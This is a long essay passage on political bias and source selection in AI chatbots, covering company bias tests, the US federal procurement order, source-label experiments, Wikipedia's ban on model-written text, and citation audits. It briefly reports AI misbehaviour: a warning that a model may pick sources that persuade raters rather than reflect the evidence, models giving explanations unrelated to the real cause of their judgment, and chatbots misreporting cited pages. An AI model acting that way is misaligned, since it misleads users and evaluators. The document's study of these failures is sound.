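OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, as many as 1% of the political answers could be biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because slanted questions are rare.

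In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the journalist Benj Edwards (2025) objected that OpenAI never defined bias. This is a little harsh, since the five faults amount to a working definition. But they mostly describe how an answer treats the user and the two sides. An answer could avoid all five and still rely on poor evidence, as long as it did so equally for both sides.

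OpenAI left web search out of the test, saying that it "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". That is a reasonable limit for a first test, but the scores don't cover cited answers, where source selection matters most.

Anthropic's test, published on November 13, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for a Democratic health policy and another to argue for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model engaged with both requests equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

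| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | | |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

*Anthropic's results from November 2025. Blank cells are figures that its announcement gives only in charts.*

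Anthropic treats the top four scores as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less certain, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It had found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. But Gemini got the highest score without one, so the missing prompt may not explain GPT-5's lower score.

Readers might distrust a company that grades its competitors with its own model, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The models could agree and still be wrong, since they may share assumptions from similar training data. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair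 of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

The test is best suited to requests for arguments. It also included questions about what research supports a position, for which the grader looked for similarly strong evidence in both answers. If the research is lopsided, this could reward false balance, because a model that reports the research accurately could score lower than one that pads the weaker case.

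Anthropic didn't measure which sources a model chose or whether they supported its claims. Grok 4 scored 96% on the test with its system prompt, four months after xAI's instructions about the media had caused trouble. xAI may have fixed the problem by then, but a model that treated most newspapers as unreliable could also do well, as long as it argued both sides with equal energy. The test also covered mainly US politics and assessed only single answers, and Anthropic cautions that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

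### What the US government asks of the models it buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 11 memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, quotes both principles in full and tells agencies how to carry out the order.

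Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The exception works somewhat like attribution, because it allows a judgment if readers can tell that it is one. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban considerably, since answers may lean without anyone intending it if, for example, a search index contains mostly one side's publications.

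Neither principle defines a reliable source or an ideological dogma. The order's title doesn't clarify these terms, since "woke" is a politically loaded word. Under Anthropic's norms, Claude would prefer a neutral word where possible.

Vought's memo deals mostly with documentation. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask how the model is instructed in system prompts to respond when reliable information is contradictory, or for the results of bias tests, including ones that use pairs of political prompts, as Anthropic's do. It can also ask about features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its answers came from.

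Agencies may therefore look for citations, but the memo doesn't require every model to provide them. It also sets no standards for choosing sources. A vendor could submit good results from OpenAI's test or Anthropic's without telling the agency anything about how its model selects sources, because OpenAI's test excludes web search and Anthropic's doesn't measure the choice of sources.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, an agency can end the contract. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there. They expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its staff to apply the two principles to all new solicitations and orders for language models.

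The government had already shown that it might drop a supplier. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that a planned government partnership with xAI fell apart after the "MechaHitler" episode.

The order may also be influencing what companies tell their models. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions to avoid the “woke AI” label* cites a trait that has Claude respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concludes that Anthropic was bringing Claude into line with political demands in the US. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, well before the order. That weakens the accusation, but the company also revised Claude's system prompt after the order and could have had more than one reason.

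### Who sets the rules and who can check them

Anyone can propose a change to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and editors debate it in public, whereas a company can change its model's instructions whenever it likes. In May 2025, one xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, and Grok repeated such views in public before the company stepped in.

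The companies reply that they publish their rules so that outsiders can criticize them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that "more people can access, understand, and help shape". Anthropic argues that a published constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. It has also released its bias test for others to run. xAI put its changes to Grok's prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

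OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four answers to each of a set of prompts. It then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared the rankings. In September 2025 it revised some of the Spec's wording, including the part on truth-seeking, partly in response to public input. But OpenAI decided which suggestions to accept. It also concedes that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so different models may interpret it differently. Wikipedia's policy is vague too, but editors work out what it means in discussions that anyone can read.

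A particular chatbot may not follow the general rules that its model's developer publishes. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models override the neutral default, except where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself. Anthropic also doesn't require outside developers to follow its political norms. In an example from OpenAI, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. A federal agency might reject a product with hidden instructions like these, because the order requires partisan judgments to be readily visible to the user.

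A user may not be able to find out by asking the chatbot, either. The Model Spec tells models to keep system prompts, non-public company policies and their hidden reasoning private by default. OpenAI has some good reasons for this. For example, a detailed policy on dangerous information may contain some of that information. The Model Spec also forbids models to apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless someone has explicitly marked those instructions as confidential.

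None of these rules requires a chatbot to list the pages it found and rejected for a given answer. Grok's logs came closest to such a list, and without them outsiders might not have learned that it was searching for Musk's opinions. But a log of search queries wouldn't show which pages the ranking program placed too low for the model to read.

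## Controlled experiments on models: how a source's name changes the answer

Developers tell their models to use reliable sources but say little about which sources are reliable, so the models have to decide. Researchers can study how they decide by giving a model the same text attributed to different sources and recording whether its answer changes.

OpenAI raised this worry in 2021, when it introduced WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that could search the web and support its answers with quotations. People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. The developers warned that a capable enough model might pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources didn't fairly reflect the evidence. Raters, like readers, can't see the pages the model passed over. A model could easily have satisfied the voters in Search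 Arena this way, since they rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

GopherCite, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, backed its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. It showed that a quotation can support a false claim, because the quoted page may be wrong.

Both were research systems, and general-purpose chatbots with built-in web search have replaced them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes invented and mismatched references as a shrinking but unsolved problem in the leading models. Better models don't remove the need for trustworthy sources, even if they cite flawlessly.

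### The same news under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models prefer some sources to others. Here, preferring a source only means choosing it more often when the content doesn't explain the choice. The 12 models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, and ten fairly small models that anyone can download. Khan and colleagues first asked each model directly which of two news outlets had higher journalistic standards. Then they showed it two equivalent articles on one topic, each labeled with an outlet's name, and asked which it would rather publish.

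The researchers calculated how often a model chose each outlet over the others. A model unaffected by names would choose each outlet about half the time, so these percentages would hardly vary. GPT-4.1 Mini's had a standard deviation of 29 points when it judged the names alone and 18 points when it chose between articles. The maximum is about 29 points, which a model would reach if it ranked 60 outlets in a fixed order, so that the top outlet won every comparison and the bottom one won none. Names still had a large effect when the model had articles to read, though a smaller one than when it saw only names.

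The next test used real news from AllSides, a website that groups articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Khan and colleagues gave the models all three articles for each of 3,855 events and asked them to choose one. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles.

Showing models the outlets' names substantially changed which articles they chose, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, models still selected it. The names therefore added to any skew the models showed against the content of right-leaning articles. Smaller models reacted less to the names than larger ones from the same developer.

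Khan and colleagues also told the models to ignore preconceptions about particular outlets and judge only the quality of the article. This made little difference and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. The models could follow other instructions about what to value. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, telling it to prioritize price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. It may be easier for a model to give weight to information in the text than to disregard what it has learned about a name.

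These results may not apply to ordinary questions, because the models had to choose an article "based on journalistic standards", and an outlet's name is evidence about its standards. The name might have less effect on the answer when a person asks a chatbot what happened at a protest.

### When documents contradict each other

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which document 13 openly available models believed when given two that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. The sources were also invented, so the models could not have learned about them in training. One document might come from a town's civil registry and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

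Schuster and colleagues measured how much naming the sources changed the probability a model gave to each answer. For example, if the first document's answer has a probability of 50% when neither document has a source, and 70% when the first is attributed to a registry and the second to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged these differences over 7,440 pairs of documents. They showed each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on where it appears.

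Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Every model preferred a document with any named source to one marked as having no source, so a name alone seems to lend a claim some credibility, even though a random username is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true.

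Repetition could overturn this ranking. When two social media users each supplied a document that contradicted a government source, all the models switched to the users' answer. This might be reasonable if the users were independent witnesses, but the models responded mostly to the second copy of the text rather than the second user. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same user's document twice, the effect was almost as large as with two users (30 points on average, compared with 34). When they put both users' names above a single copy, the effect was only about 6 points, and the models kept to the government's answer.

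Sensitivity to repetition is a serious weakness in a system that reads the web, where many sites copy the same agency report. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a credibility prompt, it cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences.

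A Wikipedia editor with two conflicting documents could attribute each claim to its source, but the models in this experiment had to pick an answer. In a follow-up, they could also say that the question couldn't be answered, but most seldom did. Schuster and colleagues didn't let the models reason step by step or write an answer in their own words, so a chatbot that can do both might handle the conflict better.

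### Changing the author

The stated author can affect how a model judges an opinion as well as a fact. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested subjects. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model. With no author given, average agreement was almost always above 90%, whichever model had written the statements.

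All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". The effect was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations. OpenAI's o3-mini fell by less than 3 points on international relations. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

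Germani and Spitale think the models attribute a government's position to its citizens and then judge the statement from that position. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA". In such cases the score measures whether the argument is typical of the supposed speaker rather than whether it is good. This is particularly unfair to dissidents, who often have less to gain by contradicting their own government and may deserve more credence. These examples are extreme, however. On the war in Gaza, nationality changed DeepSeek Reasoner's average ratings by less than 2 points.

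The reasons a model gives for its judgment can change with the label too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models chose between pieces of literary writing. They selected AI-written texts 25.8 percentage points more often when the label falsely named a human author than when it was correct. They described the same use of dialect as "authentic" under a human label and "exaggerated" under an AI label. A user who asks a chatbot why it trusted one source over another may therefore get a plausible explanation that has little to do with the actual cause.

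Newer work suggests that some label effects are small and may not carry over to decisions. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, told models that an answer was either their own or another model's. Across 40 model versions, models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions tested corrected every one under either label. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares labelled scores with blind ones and reports bias in both directions.

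*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested 505 people as well as models, and found that cues about the source biased the people's judgments of fallacies more than the models'. A chatbot that is biased by such cues could therefore still be fairer than its user.

Models can also fail to name an author at all. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on quotations from authors of similar fame. The models' accuracy in naming the author differed widely by the author's race and gender. In one example, GPT-5.1 could name the novelist Alice Walker when asked who said a quotation of hers, but left her name out when the prompt was less direct, which gave the user nobody to look up.

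### Numbers that look rigorous

Evidence that only looks good can mislead a model. This is a risk if developers try to counter the influence of a source's name by making models pay more attention to evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics.

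In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) of 48.97% to 49.03%. A study of 2,400 customers can't be that precise, because its interval would extend about two percentage points on either side.

Pradhan and Goley scored each source's influence from 0 (the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources) to 1 (it matched that source). The lone dissenter's influence on Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 when its statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid, so the error made almost no difference. In the retention example, a score of 0.67 would mean an estimate of about 60%. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the analyst's claim alone, it identified the impossible interval every time. In the conversation, it questioned the figure in about 15% of cases, and it usually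 endorsed the source anyway.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that this produced "blanket skepticism", because models that lowered their trust in impossible statistics also lowered it in valid ones. By their figures, though, the two strongest models became much better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones. The checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid statistics only from 0.58 to 0.54. For Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. However, the person writing the checklist had to know in advance what was wrong.

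These results give some support to the warning about WebGPT. A source can make a model more likely to rely on it by describing a respectable method and adding precise numbers, and a publisher who wants to be cited could learn to do both.

### When a preference is good judgment

A model that gave every source equal weight would do research badly. Suppose two documents disagree on a question with only two possible answers, which seemed equally likely beforehand. Past checks show that one source is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the first source are then 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1, so a model that ignored the sources' names would discard useful information. If both sources were right 90% of the time, the odds would be even, and consistently preferring one would be a bias.

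By the same arithmetic, a second copy of the weaker source's document should leave the odds at 6 to 1, because it contains no new evidence. If a second, independent source that was also right 60% of the time agreed with the weaker one, the odds would fall to 4 to 1, still in favour of the stronger source. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested were probably right to favour a civil registry over an anonymous user on somebody's date of birth, but they shouldn't have switched answers because the user's document appeared twice.

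Some of the preferences Khan and colleagues found also look sensible. When the models chose papers for a seminar, they selected the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They had apparently learned that a source can be authoritative on one subject but not on another, which is close to how Wikipedia's editors are supposed to judge reliability.

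Other preferences are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name but 53% of the time under its X handle. Models also reacted differently to a source's age and its founding year, which give the same information. Reliability cannot justify these differences, and an impostor could exploit them by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one.

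The preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets is harder to judge. Khan and colleagues did not compare the models' rankings with the outlets' records of error, so their experiment can't show whether the models had learned which outlets are more accurate or only which have better reputations. They also checked how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in collections of training text, but those frequencies did not explain the rankings.

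Swapping the labels doesn't settle the question either. Readers can rarely verify a news article from its text alone, so a sensible reader relies partly on who published it. If a researcher attaches a false name, both the reader and the model will draw the wrong conclusion, even if their opinion of the outlet is correct.

A justified preference can still do harm if the model must choose one source. Suppose one outlet gets 5% of its facts wrong and another gets 6% wrong. A model that always picks the more accurate outlet will never show the other, even over thousands of events, because of a one-point difference. If the two outlets lean in different directions, readers will see only one side's coverage. Due weight would require the model to use both, and to use its preference only to decide which to trust more when they conflict.

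Developers could make the model's hidden preference explicit. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each kind of source a reliability weight and multiplies it by the page's relevance to the question. In an invented example, a forum post with relevance 0.8 and weight 0.5 would score 0.40, while a health agency's page with relevance 0.6 and weight 0.9 would score 0.54 and rank first. In a test on 120 health documents, this method improved the results and kept out more planted low-quality material than ranking by relevance alone.

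That test favoured the method, because the source's type always identified the bad documents. Weights like these would also keep out a forum post by a nurse who had noticed something the agency missed. But outsiders could read the weights and argue about them, much as editors argue about the ratings of newspapers. Asking a model to judge trustworthiness may achieve less. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking the model to do this before it rewrote its answers raised its score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19.

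Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is perfect in every context. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but point out that interest groups can capture them, and that members of a marginalized group may know more about their own situation than an official does.

All these experiments change the label while holding the content fixed, or nearly so, which lets researchers attribute differences in the answers to the label. But the experiments leave out the search for pages, and a model's preference for or against an outlet has no effect if the search never returns that outlet's pages. Real questions also differ from an instruction to choose the best article, and the models' stated preferences often did not match their choices in the experiments. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend testing models under conditions close to actual use, as audits of deployed systems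 try to do.

### Models as enforcers of neutrality

Even if a model chooses its sources well, it has to report them neutrally. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule to wording. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral Medium and GPT-4 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had changed for lack of neutrality, and asked whether a given version was biased or neutral. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

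The best combination of model and prompt correctly labeled sentences as biased or neutral 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the text of Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased, while Mistral Medium called too many neutral. People also find this kind of task hard. In an earlier study, ordinary readers asked to find the biased word in a sentence succeeded only 37% of the time. Some of the answers counted as correct were doubtful, because they depended on a single editor's decision. For example, one editor had changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "treats" them, which makes the claim stronger.

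In one case, a sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 wrongly classified the sentence as biased for stating an opinion as fact, even though it attributed the opinion to the advertisement. The model had apparently reacted to the word "hypocrite" and missed the attribution.

GPT-4 was better at rewriting. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but editors had removed only 37% of the words it cut. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about 4 for the editors, and it added more than it deleted. In one version, it wrote that the herbal clinic "claims to treat" the conditions, which avoids endorsing the treatment but uses a verb that Wikipedia's policy warns against.

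Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 people pairs of rewrites without saying who had written them. They rated the model's version more neutral about 70% of the time and usually found it more fluent. The smoother style may have influenced their neutrality ratings. The participants also couldn't check whether the added words were true, which is a large part of an editor's job.

Later models are probably much better at this. Their good scores on Anthropic's test of even-handedness don't prove it, because the test doesn't compare them with Wikipedia's editors. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that models' changes helped news reach readers across party lines, and that the models overestimated how well the changes worked.

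### Wikipedia's restriction on model-written text

On November 24, 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline, quoted by Willison, against using language models to create new articles "from scratch". On March 20, 2026, they replaced it with a broader rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, but the model must not "introduce content of its own", as quoted in Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

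The stated reason for the rule is that model-written text often violates several of the core content policies. Editors' workload was also a reason. 404 Media, which published Maiberg's article, quotes a complaint that reports to administrators increasingly concerned language models and that editors were "being overwhelmed". A volunteer may need an hour to check the references in an article that someone else generated in a minute. The extra changes that GPT-4 made to each sentence would have added to this work.

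Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). In October, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covered a volunteer's account of the ban, including the problem of unreliable citations. Wales's judgment may be too harsh for the best current models with web search, but Wikipedia can't control which model a contributor uses, and a volunteer who finds a false citation can't tell how good the model that produced it was.

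The rule probably keeps some good work out of Wikipedia. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models. Experienced editors used them to contribute more widely and knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's policies, and their work was usually well received. New editors relied on the models to fill gaps in their knowledge and often couldn't tell what was wrong with the result, so others rejected their work. A rule that treated the two groups differently would be more precise, but harder to apply and less welcoming to newcomers.

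Enforcement is difficult because some people naturally write like a language model. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should check whether a text complies with the content policies and look at the contributor's recent edits, rather than reject it for its style alone.

The prohibition covers generating and rewriting text, but not finding sources. Some editors Zhou and colleagues interviewed used models to search for sources, and one thought the model was better at it than he was. An editor can ask a chatbot what to read, check every page it suggests and write each sentence himself. The article would comply with the ban, but the model's preferences would have influenced which sources the article cites.

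## Audits of deployed systems: which sources AI answers cite and whether they support the text

Auditors of deployed systems test products as the public uses them, including the built-in search, and record which pages the answers cite. This lets them study the search stage, which experiments with false labels leave out. But auditors do not control what the model reads, so any pattern they find may come from users' questions, the search index, the ranking program or the model.

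### Which news outlets get cited

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzes 24,069 conversations from Search Arena, a website where visitors vote between pairs of anonymous chatbots. The conversations took place from March to May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 links, 9% of which went to news outlets.

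OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news links and the Associated Press 12.2%. Models from the same company cited much the same outlets, but the outlets varied considerably between companies, so a person's choice of chatbot affects which news sources she sees.

Yang measured political lean with scores based on who shared an outlet's links among more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registration records. An outlet scores −1 if only Democrats share it and +1 if only Republicans do. Yang counted scores between −0.33 and 0.33 as centrist.

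| Company | Left-leaning | Centrist | Right-leaning | High-quality | Top 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% |

*Shares of each company's news links, from Yang. The quality figures cover only outlets with a quality rating.*

The centrist shares of Google and Perplexity are swapped here because, as given in Yang's text, Google's three shares would add up to about 102% and Perplexity's to about 98%. With the swap, each row adds up to roughly 100%.

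The scores reflect an outlet's audience rather than its content. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning because of who shared their links on Twitter. The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian count as centrist, but many conservatives would put them on the left, and by their standard the table understates the leftward lean.

### Why a small share doesn't prove bias

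Yang calls the pattern a "pronounced liberal bias" and notes that left-leaning and centrist outlets together received over 98% of news links. Most of those links went to centrist outlets, so the combined figure is weak evidence of a liberal bias. But Perplexity's models still cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and OpenAI's did so about 48 times as often.

To call this bias, we would need to know how often an unbiased system would have cited each side. There is no agreed baseline for that, just as there is none for the slant of Wikipedia's articles. A 1% share of the links would be proportionate if right-leaning outlets published 1% of the pages that could help to answer these questions. If they published 20%, the systems cited them at a twentieth of the proportionate rate, and we would then have to ask how accurate those pages were.

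The baseline also depends on the questions. Most of the questions in Yang's data weren't political, and many were about technology, sport or entertainment. A site that mainly publishes political opinion has little to offer on those topics, whichever party it supports.

Yang tried to account for this with a regression on 9,098 English-language answers, controlling for the topic and purpose of the question, the user's country and other factors. The lean remained, and Yang concluded that it comes mainly from the AI systems. That conclusion goes too far, because the regression didn't measure which pages existed. If right-leaning outlets published little on all of the topics, every system would rarely cite them, whatever the topic.

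In 1,534 votes between answers that both cited news, neither the political lean nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected which answer people chose. This fits the evidence that people rarely open the links. The answers cited too few right-leaning sources to show much about how users react to them. But the result suggests that a company would gain little in these votes by choosing its sources more carefully.

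### Ordinary search as a comparison

One practical baseline for AI citations is the results of an ordinary search engine. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI systems and compared the systems' links with the first page of results from Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

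The AI systems cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the search engines returned 10.3. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini in 38%. Of all the websites in the data, 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary search results, 37% only in AI answers, and the remaining quarter only in ordinary results. When the two overlapped, the website was most often the top result on Google or Bing.

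The AI systems also spread their links slightly more evenly across websites than the search engines did. Yang's figures on concentration cover only news and include no ordinary search engine, so they don't show that AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search.

Zhang and colleagues measured political lean using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets from −10 (left) to 10 (right). All eight services, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average. Yang describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which an AI tool that combined GPT-4o with a news database leaned slightly less left than Google News did.

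These comparisons make it less likely that the language models produce most of the lean. The AI systems mostly cited different websites from those the search engines returned, but their sources still leaned the same way. We would expect this if the lean came from the pages available on the web, or from how the raters separate left from right. Sharing a lean with search results doesn't make the AI citations neutral, because Google's ranking program also selects sources and nobody has shown that its selection is fair.

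Zhang and colleagues also report that Grok was the least neutral system, because only 16% of its answers had sources with an average score of exactly zero. This test is strange because an answer that cited one far-left and one far-right outlet would pass, while one that cited a single outlet slightly off centre would fail. A system that cites few sources is also less likely to have their scores cancel out.

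Their credibility scores are even harder to interpret. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Wikipedia low, at −0.9 on the study's scale from −10 to 10. Wikipedia made up 32% of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's, so Gemini's low credibility largely reflects one rater's opinion of Wikipedia. Bing scored best, but 28% of its rated results were pages on its own website, bing.com. Scores like these could hardly have supported any conclusion other than the study's, that AI systems are no more credible than ordinary search engines.

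### Relying on fact-checkers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested models on a more clearly political task. They gave 15 models claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and counted an answer as correct if it matched the rating. They tested the models with web search on 6,137 claims.

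Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each of the six ratings equal weight, and raised the score of its smaller version by 0.35. The models may have improved because search let them find the published ratings. GPT-4o with search linked to at least one page for 64% of the claims, and for 46% of the claims, or about 72% of the answers with links, it linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating.

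The models also often cited two other fact-checking sites, FactCheck.org and Snopes, along with Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. The Gemini models gave almost no links, so the findings about sources come from two versions of one company's model, both now well out of date.

In another part of the experiment, DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o's score reached 0.90. The summaries included PolitiFact's ratings, so this shows only that a model can find and repeat a verdict, not reach one itself. The paper recommends such curated collections for fact-checking. They would probably make answers more accurate, but whoever curates the collection would then be making the judgments.

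A chatbot could make this clear by writing "PolitiFact rated this claim false", but the experiment scored only the rating, so a model got no credit for naming the rating's source.

The cited sources were mostly reliable and tended to lean left, even without PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues, including Yang, used the same audience scores as Yang's study. They report "a strong liberal bias", but their most-cited source, PolitiFact, scored about −0.3, which is centrist by the cut-off in Yang's study.

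The paper leaves open whether the lean comes from the model, the search program or the information available. Researchers could test the last explanation fairly easily for fact-checks by listing every one published about each claim and seeing which ones the model cited. If only PolitiFact had examined a claim, the model had no conservative fact-check to cite. But availability would not explain why the model always cited PolitiFact if three organizations had examined the claim.

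### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

Researchers can measure the lean and quality of cited sources from a list of web addresses. To measure citation support, someone has to read each cited page and compare it with the sentence that cites it, which takes much longer and involves more judgment.

Checking which sources a system cites can give a very different result from checking whether those sources support its text. Yang describes an audit of Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot relied mostly on professional news outlets and rarely passed on deliberate disinformation, but it often misreported what the articles said or credited the wrong source, and many of its links were broken. It also favoured English-language sources from Britain and the United States, even when people asked about Taiwan in other languages.

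If 90% of a chatbot's cited sentences link to a good outlet and 70% match the page they link to, as few as 60% may do both. In that case, another 30% would link to a good outlet but misreport the page, and the outlet's reputation would make those false sentences more believable. In-text attribution makes this worse in one respect, because "Reuters reported that the closure hurt the shops" is itself false if Reuters didn't report that, and unfair to Reuters.

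An answer can also be one-sided even when its sources support every sentence. If somebody asks why a road closure ruined the shops, a chatbot may search for pages that explain why it did and quote them correctly. An auditor who checked each sentence against its link would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, she would also have to ask why the closure helped the shops, and check whether each answer mentioned the other's evidence. Yang cites an earlier audit of more than 1,000 answers from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity to 48 questions of public interest. It warned that the systems' choice of sources could amplify confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

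### Grokipedia as a change of source rule

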